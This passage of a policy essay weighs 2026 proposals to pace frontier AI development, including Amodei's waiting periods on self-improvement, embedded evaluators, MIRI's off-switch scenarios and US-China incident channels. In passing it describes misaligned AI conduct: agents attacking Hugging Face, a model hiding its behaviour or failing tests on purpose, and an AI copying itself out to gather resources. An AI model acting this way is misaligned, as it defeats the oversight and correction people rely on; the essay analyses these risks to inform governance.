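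The reply is strongest if similar faults cause both small and large failures, because fixing the faults behind the small ones then prevents the large ones. It is weakest if the decisive failure depends on abilities that earlier systems didn't have. Incident reports could help show whether corrections transfer to later systems. Each report could record which earlier correction should have prevented the failure, and whether that correction was still working. If fixes made after the Hugging Face attack repeatedly failed in later models, there would be evidence, before the critical try, against relying on iteration. If the fixes kept working, that would be encouraging, though an AI that successfully hid its behaviour might produce the same record.

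Someone who thinks alignment must work the first time also needs to know when that first attempt is near. Arnold and Llerena note that developers are likely to use their most capable models internally before releasing them to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The confidential summaries of internal risks could therefore warn officials earlier than a report published at release. SB 53 limits the value of that warning because it requires companies to summarize only the assessments they make and sets no minimum standard for them.

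A warning must also reach someone who can act on it. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the federal government, but that permission doesn't cover internal-risk summaries. New York's law lets state officials share both with other government bodies. A national government that received a warning could demand more information, warn other countries, or decide that development should stop.

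Whistleblowers matter for the same reason. An employee who sees that a company is about to run a dangerous system can tell the authorities before there is any incident to report. If alignment must work the first time, that could be the most valuable report officials ever receive, provided they have the power to stop the run and use it in time. SB 53 doesn't give them that power. The emergency orders in Bauer-Kahan's bill might, if officials could use them before an incident as well as to contain one.

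## The 2026 proposals to slow the pace of development

A developer that reports a failure still needs time to fix it before building a stronger model. By the summer of 2026, many people who build frontier models feared they would soon run out of that time. Dario Amodei, the best known of them, still expected developers to align AI by learning from one model to the next. But he and others began to ask for pacing, which means slowing capability gains without stopping development.

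### The petition of July 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed.

The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can learn to understand or control it. People may need to slow development to gain time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

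The proposals don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was necessary. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Such knowledge matters in a situation like Carlsmith's stag hunt, where each side will hold back only if it expects the others to do so. An engineer at OpenAI could now see that senior people at Anthropic shared the worry, and vice versa.

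### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

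Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, did not agree, and officials in Washington later called the idea a hoax.

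### When slowing down is useful

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and still thinks he was right. He says it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time, because models could not yet act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models, by contrast, an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

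Belrose used much the same reasoning in 2023 to argue against pausing at all, because researchers would learn most from models that hadn't been built yet. Her argument still has some force, since next year's models will be more informative than this year's, and someone who always waits for better models to study will never slow down. Amodei's case for slowing down also requires that the risks of moving on now outweigh what researchers would learn. He thinks they do, because developers already have more faults than they have time to study, and the next failures could be far more harmful.

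Unfixed faults could build up if a developer releases new generations of AI faster than it can fix them. Suppose each generation has 12 serious faults and the developer can fix two a month. If it releases a generation every four months, it fixes only eight faults before the next release, leaving 20 unfixed after five generations. Slowing to one generation every six months would give it time to fix all 12.

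The developer could also avoid the backlog by fixing faults faster. If it fixed four a month, it would finish each generation in three months and wouldn't need to slow down. The case for pacing therefore depends on the empirical claim that AI speeds up capability research more than it speeds up safety research.

The evidence for the first half of that claim is fairly good. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers credited much of the speedup to AI. Nobody has published a comparable figure for safety research. One reason to expect a smaller gain there is that an AI can try thousands of ways to raise a test score and see at once which ones worked, whereas people often can't tell whether a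 model has become more honest or only better at appearing so. Still, someone who expected AI to help equally with both kinds of research would have much less reason to slow down.

### Amodei's three steps

The plan in the September essay starts with embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access to each frontier company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

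Any promise to slow down depends on this kind of access, because a company can keep a model private for months while using it for research, and an outsider who sees only public releases can't tell. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

Next, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such an agreement could be illegal without government help, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back their products. Altman told reporters that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company needs neither to act by itself, for example by admitting evaluators, but rivals might need one or the other to agree to train their models more slowly.

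The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting these governments to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares the idea to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other.

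But inspectors could count missiles more easily than they could see which model a research team is using inside a data centre. Amodei acknowledges that verification is difficult. So far, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. The hotline could help both governments learn from failures, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

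### The five principles

Amodei turned part of the plan into an outline for a federal law on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would apply to companies at or near the frontier and has five main elements:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test and audit frontier models.
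3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Capability gains are paced so that safety and security can keep up.

Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block only the release of a model. He now wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well, through a defined administrative process. This change closes the most important gap in the June proposal.

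States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both points but doubts that liability alone would be enough.

### The speed limit on recursive self-improvement

The waiting period is the newest part of the proposal. Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models for routine jobs, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding the process. He calls this "full RSI", says AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and thinks no company should attempt it.

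He would draw a line between these extremes with a waiting period. Once a company has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Research would not stop during the wait, because the company could go on using its older models. Suppose the new model would make research *a* times as fast as the old one does. A wait of *w* days then costs the company

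*w* × (1 − 1/*a*) days.

If the new model would speed up research by half (*a* = 1.5), a 90-day wait delays research by 30 days. The delay is about eight days if the model would speed up research by only a tenth, and 81 days if it would make research ten times as fast. So the rule has little effect when AI is only a modest help and much more when progress is about to accelerate out of control, which is when people would most want the rule.

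The wait also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. If each model must wait 90 days before it helps develop the next, at most about four models a year can build on their predecessors, or about six with a 60-day wait. Without a wait, the number depends only on how quickly the company can train models.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect with a more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project. If the 60-to-90-day rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and Lifland calls the assumption of full coverage generous.

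Deciding which models must wait is a problem because someone has to define "significantly greater". A company might improve its model by 5% ten times and argue that no single step was significant. The final model would be about 63% better (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and the company would never have waited. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

A slowdown would also need a measure of capability. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which usually means how well a model predicts text. A regulator could calculate this easily, but a model can become much better at AI research without becoming much better at predicting text, especially if the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. Tests of research ability would be more relevant, though a model might fail them on purpose.

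The rule must also separate capabilities research from safety research. In the version Anthropic has adopted for itself, staff may use a new model for safety and security work while they wait. This suits the iterative view, because it gives safety research a head start with the best available tool. But the two kinds of research are as hard to separate here as in MIRI's research ban, and a company in a hurry could describe much of its ordinary research as alignment.

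Embedded evaluators could examine records of which model each team used and for what. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei suggests giving the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence new powers so that it could decide when a pause is warranted. The agency would need to catch violations fairly quickly, because if inspectors took four months to discover that a company had skipped a 90-day wait, the company might already have finished its next model.

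Some critics think a limit isn't enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than a hundred protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement on the day the company's shares began trading. Supporters of a ban would also have to say where routine use of AI in research ends and recursive self-improvement begins.

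### Thresholds or a limit on research computing

A government could slow development beyond the waiting period in two main ways. It could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying a model above some capability threshold until their safety and security have improved to match. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because a company that makes its models safer can go ahead sooner.

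Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. Under Amodei's rule, officials would have to judge whether a model was safe enough, and the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about that. They can measure computing power without knowing whether a model is aligned.

If alignment can be fixed by iteration, a threshold creates better incentives than a limit on research computing, provided the judgement behind the threshold can be trusted. That judgement is hard to trust at present. METR found Anthropic's own evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and a regulator would start with similar evidence. A limit on research computing could slow progress while people improve the tests, but it would not reward careful companies, and it would restrict safety experiments unless the law exempted them.

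### What has changed since September

Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January or later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of its capabilities research. Parekh adds that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

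The waiting period is one of these experiments. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic will wait only 14 days, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. With 14-day waits, a chain of models could have 26 links a year.

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, before Amodei's first essay. Altman has since promised to admit embedded evaluators, and ABC News reported in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. OpenAI also proposed safety documents for frontier training runs, and both companies signed the White House Accord, which asks for outside auditors. Google DeepMind has been less restrained. The day before Amodei's November essay, it credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models.

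These steps have not yet produced a measured slowdown. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled mostly covers the period before they began, so it can't show whether they work. Lifland's model predicts that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come only about two weeks later. In the same model, the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

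The training delay achieves so little because research continues in the meantime. When Anthropic starts the run in January, it can use whatever its researchers learned in November and December. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that the delay is a substantial commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic could lose ground to its competitors without slowing AI development overall.

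Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't seem alarmed by the sacrifice. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that investors would punish a company for a longer wait.

### Whether careful operation is enough

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the most important premise without arguing for it. In November, Amodei wrote that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz describes this as a belief that excellent operations and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that they will for superintelligence.

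Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's strategy is self-defeating. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which rivals copy whatever responsible practices help Anthropic attract staff and customers. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is a good example of this. But Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and staying ahead pushes its rivals to build stronger models too. Amodei admits this tension. Mowshowitz thinks even the leading labs' best practices are woefully inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the field.

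Amodei would reply that developers can change the odds. He rejects the comparison of AI to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, since the outcome depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He is right that these efforts matter, but he and Mowshowitz disagree about how far they can lower the risk for systems nobody has built. The decline in misbehaviour that Leike recorded in Anthropic's models supports Amodei, while the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's methods support Mowshowitz.

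Lifland also objects that a year or two probably isn't long enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He expects this to take many years of slowdown, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to reach a deal with China.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him in charge. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they become inconvenient. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which later raised $81 billion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) sees commercial reasons for slowing an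 expensive race.

Karpf's most useful criticism is that embedded evaluators, whom a company invites, lack the power of bank supervisors. The government requires banks to admit supervisors and can impose large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that salary to apply for one eventually. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose its fraud.

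METR's published reviews of Anthropic are a partial answer, since they were critical even though Anthropic controlled METR's access. But METR admitted that worry about future invitations had affected how it worded parts of its report on OpenAI. A law could reduce these pressures by having a regulator choose and pay evaluators, and by requiring evaluators to wait before taking a job at a company they had assessed.

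Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf's objection, because he asks for a law that would also bind Anthropic and let officials block its models. But Anthropic is still helping to design the rules, and a rule modelled on its existing practices would be less of a burden for Anthropic than for its rivals.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, takes the opposite view, saying that companies may slow down without new rules. They may, but Anthropic, acting alone, has just chosen to wait 14 days, although its chief executive thinks the right wait is 60 to 90 days. A law would let Anthropic wait longer without giving American rivals a lead.

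Such a law may come too late for the danger Amodei described in September, which he thought could arrive between March and September 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

### China and the length of the delay

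An American law also wouldn't slow Chinese companies. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In September, he hoped for an extra year or two. Even if the lead were twelve months and the slowdown gained only one year, slowing down in the United States alone would use up the whole lead.

He would make up the difference by negotiating and by tightening export controls on chips, which might slow China and so lengthen the American lead. But export controls may make negotiation harder, since China has less reason to accept a limit on the pace of development from a country trying to keep it behind. Lifland suspects that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to make the risk very small, and argues that this would take far longer than the American lead allows.

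A shorter slowdown is easier to defend. Mowshowitz, who wants much more than Amodei does, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland expects the proposed waiting period to cause a delay of roughly two months, which would leave most of a six-month lead intact.

### What pacing assumes about retries

People can support pacing without believing that alignment must work the first time. It is enough to believe that corrections take time, that new capabilities are arriving faster than corrections, and that the time gained will go into making more corrections. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) even supports pacing as a way to speed up development, on the principle that smooth progress turns out to be fast progress.

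In the worked example with eleven generations, slower development might let each round of correction cut the failure rate by a quarter instead of a fifth. If every lesson transfers, the eleventh generation's risk of failure would then fall from 5.4% to 0.5 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If no lessons transfer, the eleventh generation would still fail half the time.

Someone who expects the second result could still support Amodei's plan, because embedded evaluators and a government able to block training would also be useful for a halt. But the 90-day waiting period wouldn't reassure them much, because a company could run the new model for safety research during it. If that model could take power, the critical try would already have begun.

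Amodei's refusal to stop is therefore consistent with the rest of his position. He calls a stop "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. The last reason separates pacing from a halt, and he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind about it. His fifth principle might still lead to a halt, since a government that barred companies from passing a capability threshold without matching safeguards would have imposed one if nobody could build those safeguards.

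## Building the ability to halt before deciding to halt

Amodei says that halting AI development is undesirable, while MIRI's governance researchers consider a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction. Yet Anthropic and MIRI have both said that people should now build the means to halt development and decide later whether to use them.

To halt AI development, a government needs legal authority over the companies, knowledge of where the chips are, and a way to check that rivals have stopped too. Putting these in place could take years, so a government that starts only after a frightening incident may finish too late.

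### MIRI's four scenarios

Six months before MIRI's draft treaty, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) described four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rated each for four dangers. One of these dangers, "lock-in", means the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
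|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop together, and later stop | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government control | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival powers slow one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

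These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Light-Touch was roughly the situation when they wrote. They reject it because companies race one another, can't protect their models from foreign spies, and may openly release models that help terrorists. Better defences might not be enough, since some weapons, such as engineered diseases, are much easier to use than to stop. They also doubt Light-Touch would last, because governments will want control of any technology that could decide a war.

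A US National Project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models from spreading, avoid provoking a war and align a superintelligence. It would then have to turn its technical lead into power over everyone else without its own leaders seizing that power. If, for illustration, it had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of these six requirements, it would have only about a 26% chance of meeting them all. Someone who thinks iteration can fix alignment might raise the chance of alignment to 95%, but the overall chance would still be only about 31%. One can therefore reject this scenario without believing that alignment must work the first time.

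Under the Threat of Sabotage, each power must be able to see what its rival is building and disrupt it before the rival gains a decisive advantage. AI projects would need security that keeps out terrorists but still lets in foreign spies. That may be possible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but it would be harder if training needed fewer. Barnett and Scher point out that keeping this arrangement stable might require the powers to monitor one another so closely that it would resemble an off switch anyway.

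They admit that their preferred scenario is difficult to bring about, delays the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy", since it leaves open how development would resume. The case for it also depends partly on how one rates the danger of losing control. A reader who expects companies to fix alignment as they go would rate Light-Touch as safer than the paper does, though still exposed to theft and misuse.

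### What an off switch would consist of

The "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI development and use everywhere, for decades if necessary. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries. Barnett and Scher divide the work of building the off switch into three stages.

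The first is an emergency response, in case an AI copies itself out of its developer's computers and starts gathering resources. Governments would need a rehearsed plan, several independent ways to shut down a data centre, and circuit breakers to keep failures from spreading through the power grid or the stock market.

The next stage would be a short pause of months or years. If American companies were far enough ahead, the United States could pause first and use its lead to negotiate. The sacrifice would also show other countries that it took the danger seriously. If the lead were small, China would have to stop at the same time. The last stage would be a moratorium of years or decades. It would need the much more intrusive controls on research and small groups of chips that MIRI later put into its draft treaty.

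An off switch could also have levels, so that officials could stop one kind of activity without stopping everything. The smallest useful version might work only inside the United States. Barnett and Scher ask whether a president could halt AI development tomorrow. The Trump administration gave a partial answer in June 2026, when it reportedly used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public access. This crude off switch applied to one company's products and did not stop anyone from training models.

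The nearest precedents are the treaty banning biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barnett and Scher concede that neither is very close. AI will probably be extremely useful until it has to be halted, and the computers that could train a dangerous model also do much harmless work.

### Anthropic's version

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic's research institute published in June 2026, makes a similar request, based on evidence about the speed of progress. The length of tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. People still chose most of the research problems. But if models began to design their successors, the rare misalignment in today's models might compound across generations until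 people lost control.

The institute's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, but they did not call for an immediate pause. They think a company that stopped alone would change who was in front without creating the wider discussion that is missing. A useful pause, they argue, would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. A credible agreement must also specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

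Anthropic says "we expect that we would" slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and it concerns a temporary pause, whereas MIRI's researchers want to be able to stop for decades. The two organisations therefore agree on much of the first two stages of the off switch, but less on the third. The length of the pause affects what governments would have to build, since inspectors could enforce a six-month pause by watching the largest data centres, but that would not be enough to enforce a thirty-year pause.

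Even the easier version would be hard. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that earlier systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". This difficulty is a reason to doubt that the machinery will work, but also to start building it early.

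### What the option is worth

Someone who is unsure which view is right can still work out whether the preparation is worth doing. Suppose a government will have to decide in a few years whether to allow the first system that could take power. Allowing it carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if the iterative view is right and a 50% risk if the first-try view is right. These risks are close to the top and bottom rows of the earlier worked example.

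The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each percentage point of risk counts as a loss of one point. A halt counts as a loss of 20 points, for delayed cures, lost income and the dangers of enforcement, and preparing for one counts as a loss of one point.

An official who gives the first-try view a 20% chance would expect to lose

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 points

by going ahead. A halt costs 20, so she would not order one today. But suppose evidence will show which view is right before she has to decide. If she is able to halt, she will do so only if the first-try view turns out to be right, and her expected loss falls to

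0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

The ability to halt saves her six points and costs one.

Real evidence will be less clear. Suppose an alarm sounds 60% of the time if the first-try view is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Halting after a true alarm saves 30 points, and halting after a false one wastes 15. The option is then worth

0.2 × 0.6 × 30 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 points,

which is still more than it costs. The table repeats the calculation for people with other opinions.

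| Chance that the first-try view is right | Value of being able to halt, with perfect evidence | Value with the unreliable alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 points | 0 |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 15 points | 8.3 points |
| 80% | 24 points | 21 points |

Someone who gives the first-try view a 5% chance would ignore the unreliable alarm because it would probably be false, so the ability to halt is worth nothing to them. Someone who gives it an 80% chance would halt even without an alarm, but can't do so without the machinery. With this alarm, preparing is worthwhile for anyone who gives the first-try view more than about a 13% chance. People who disagree strongly about whether to halt can therefore agree to prepare.

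Better tests of alignment make an off switch more valuable, because a weak alarm may not change an official's decision. If the alarm sounded only 30% of the time when the first-try view was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong, the official who gives that view a 20% chance would ignore the alarm too, and would have paid for an off switch without using it.

This is a problem for anyone who finds the first-try view plausible, because on that view there may be no alarm. In the earlier worked example, the first ten generations looked the same whether the eleventh was fairly safe or had an even chance of failing. If nothing informative will happen before the critical try, the official gains nothing by waiting and has to choose with the evidence she already has.

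### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

Governments have so far done more to share warnings than to act on them. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each government would be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share testing methods.

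In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what kinds of incidents to report, or what to do afterwards. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a prompt call could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But a government can report only what it knows, and Hugging Face disclosed that attack before OpenAI's security system raised an alarm.

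A channel meant for an emergency some years away also has to outlast the leaders who set it up, and this one may not. The two countries held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says it did not survive the change of American administration.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule covers how armies use AI and would not help anyone stop a training run.

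### The UN calls and the Manchester Compact

In the week of that Washington summit, AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel described current safeguards as "unravelling", and that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

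Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His opposition rules out the Security Council, one of the authorities MIRI's researchers suggested for an off switch, because the United States can veto its resolutions. But a few days later he agreed to the hotline with China, so he may be more willing to accept a narrow deal between two powers than a global body. An off switch that began with the United States and China would cover most frontier development.

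Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but wanted practical measures. He asked every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and ban companies that don't meet basic safety requirements from its market. Countries without frontier developers could use such a ban. An American company would lose some customers but could still train a dangerous model at home.

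Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made the most recent proposal on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
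3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham also asked the institute to publish its briefing to him. According to the article, the briefing warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (the problem of transfer).

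The Compact has two advantages over the UN declaration. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, and the first guardrail includes the ability to step in. But Burnham has not specified who would step in, what evidence would trigger it, or what would happen to a company that refused. None of the guardrails requires a developer to stop. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. A British law, however, could give Britain some power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

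The hotline, the UN declaration and the Compact could all help people notice danger or talk about it. So far, none of them answers Anthropic's three questions about what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would decide.

### An option that nobody uses

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thinks Anthropic wants people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take". He sees the proposal as a way to promote the company before its stock market listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained that Anthropic warns of disaster, races ahead anyway, and then asks the government to save people from Anthropic.

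Anthropic has since delayed a training run and paused the general release of new advanced models without waiting for its rivals. This counts somewhat against Marcus, but both steps were modest, and a joint pause would be a much harder test for the company. Governments might not use the option to halt either. American officials and technology executives often argue that any slowdown would give China a decisive advantage (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026), and they could make the same argument when a warning came.

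An option can be worth having even if people may fail to use it. In the example above, the ability to halt was worth 2.4 points to an official who would always act on the alarm. Since preparing subtracts one point, it is still worthwhile if she is more than about 42% likely to act.

People who want a halt now worry instead that preparation could replace stopping. A government can point to its hotline and its summit while companies train the next model. Barnett and Scher accept this risk because they see too little political support for an immediate halt. They suggest war games and joint exercises to prepare for emergencies. A more demanding rehearsal, in which frontier companies actually stopped training for a few days while inspectors checked, would show whether the procedures worked and whether anyone was willing to use them.

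### Stopping too late

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that false alarms could be costly, and that if officials press the switch too late, "humanity loses". They also observe that evidence that convinces some people leaves others unmoved. For example, Sanders took the Hugging Face attack as grounds for a permanent ban and Amodei took it as grounds for slowing down, but no government stopped frontier training because of it.

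Anthropic considers it possible that people will be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether misalignment is fading or compounding. In that case, anyone waiting for a clear warning would never get one. The ability to halt must also exist before a dangerous model's weights become freely available, because nobody can recall the model after that.

Governments could reduce the first problem by agreeing in advance which test results would trigger a stop, as companies do in their if-then commitments. They could go further and require frontier training to stop on a set date unless reviewers agreed to renew permission. Ambiguous evidence would then lead to a pause instead of another model. People who think alignment must work the first time would welcome this, but those who trust iteration would object that divided reviewers might block useful work for years over a danger that didn't exist.

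### Who controls the switch

Whoever could stop all dangerous AI development would have a great deal of power. A president could use it against a company that had offended him, or a country could use it to shut down its rivals' systems and keep its own. Belrose fears that a global enforcement body could become a tyranny, and that risk exists once the means to halt AI development are in place, even before anyone orders a halt. Intruders could also misuse the off switch, and Barnett and Scher mention that a misaligned AI might use it to turn off other AIs.

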